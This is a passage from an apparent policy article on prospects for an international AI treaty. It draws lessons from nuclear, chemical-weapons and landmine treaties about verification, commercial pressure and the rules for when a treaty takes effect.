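The members could still prepare for a stronger agreement. Norway, Germany and Singapore could use their own data centres to start the five years of verification work that Harack and colleagues think is needed. The 1996 nuclear test ban is a useful precedent. It has never taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

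### What has moved reluctant powers

Fear of a crisis can help governments break a deadlock. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed a partial ban in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The ban covered only tests that each country could check from outside. It left out underground tests because the three couldn't agree on inspections. A secret AI training run is more like an underground test, because other countries would struggle to check it from outside.

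The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under commercial pressure. The convention restricted trade with non-members and was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. American chemical companies feared losing exports, so they lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it was due to take effect.

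OpenAI and Anthropic could play a similar role, since both have asked for rules that bind their competitors. They would have a stronger reason to lobby for an international regulator if staying outside it meant losing customers in Europe, Canada and Australia. Nvidia would probably lobby against any regulator that reduced demand for chips.

Some powers join a treaty only once it no longer threatens their position. China and France acceded to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, under terms that let both keep their nuclear weapons. Waiting for each power to feel secure could delay an AI treaty just as long, and a country that had already built superintelligence might see no need to join.

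A treaty that the main rival powers have not joined can also lose members. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, China and Russia have not. Finland joined in 2012 and left in January 2026, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and was not bound by the ban. The Finnish government that left the treaty now leads the call for control of frontier AI.

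The rule for when a treaty takes effect can determine how much pressure it puts on a reluctant power. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single country could block it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, so each of them has a veto. An AI treaty on testing, incident reports and market access could take effect once any set number of states ratified it, even without the United States or China. A treaty limiting the pace of development should require both to ratify, because neither would slow down if the other remained free to race.
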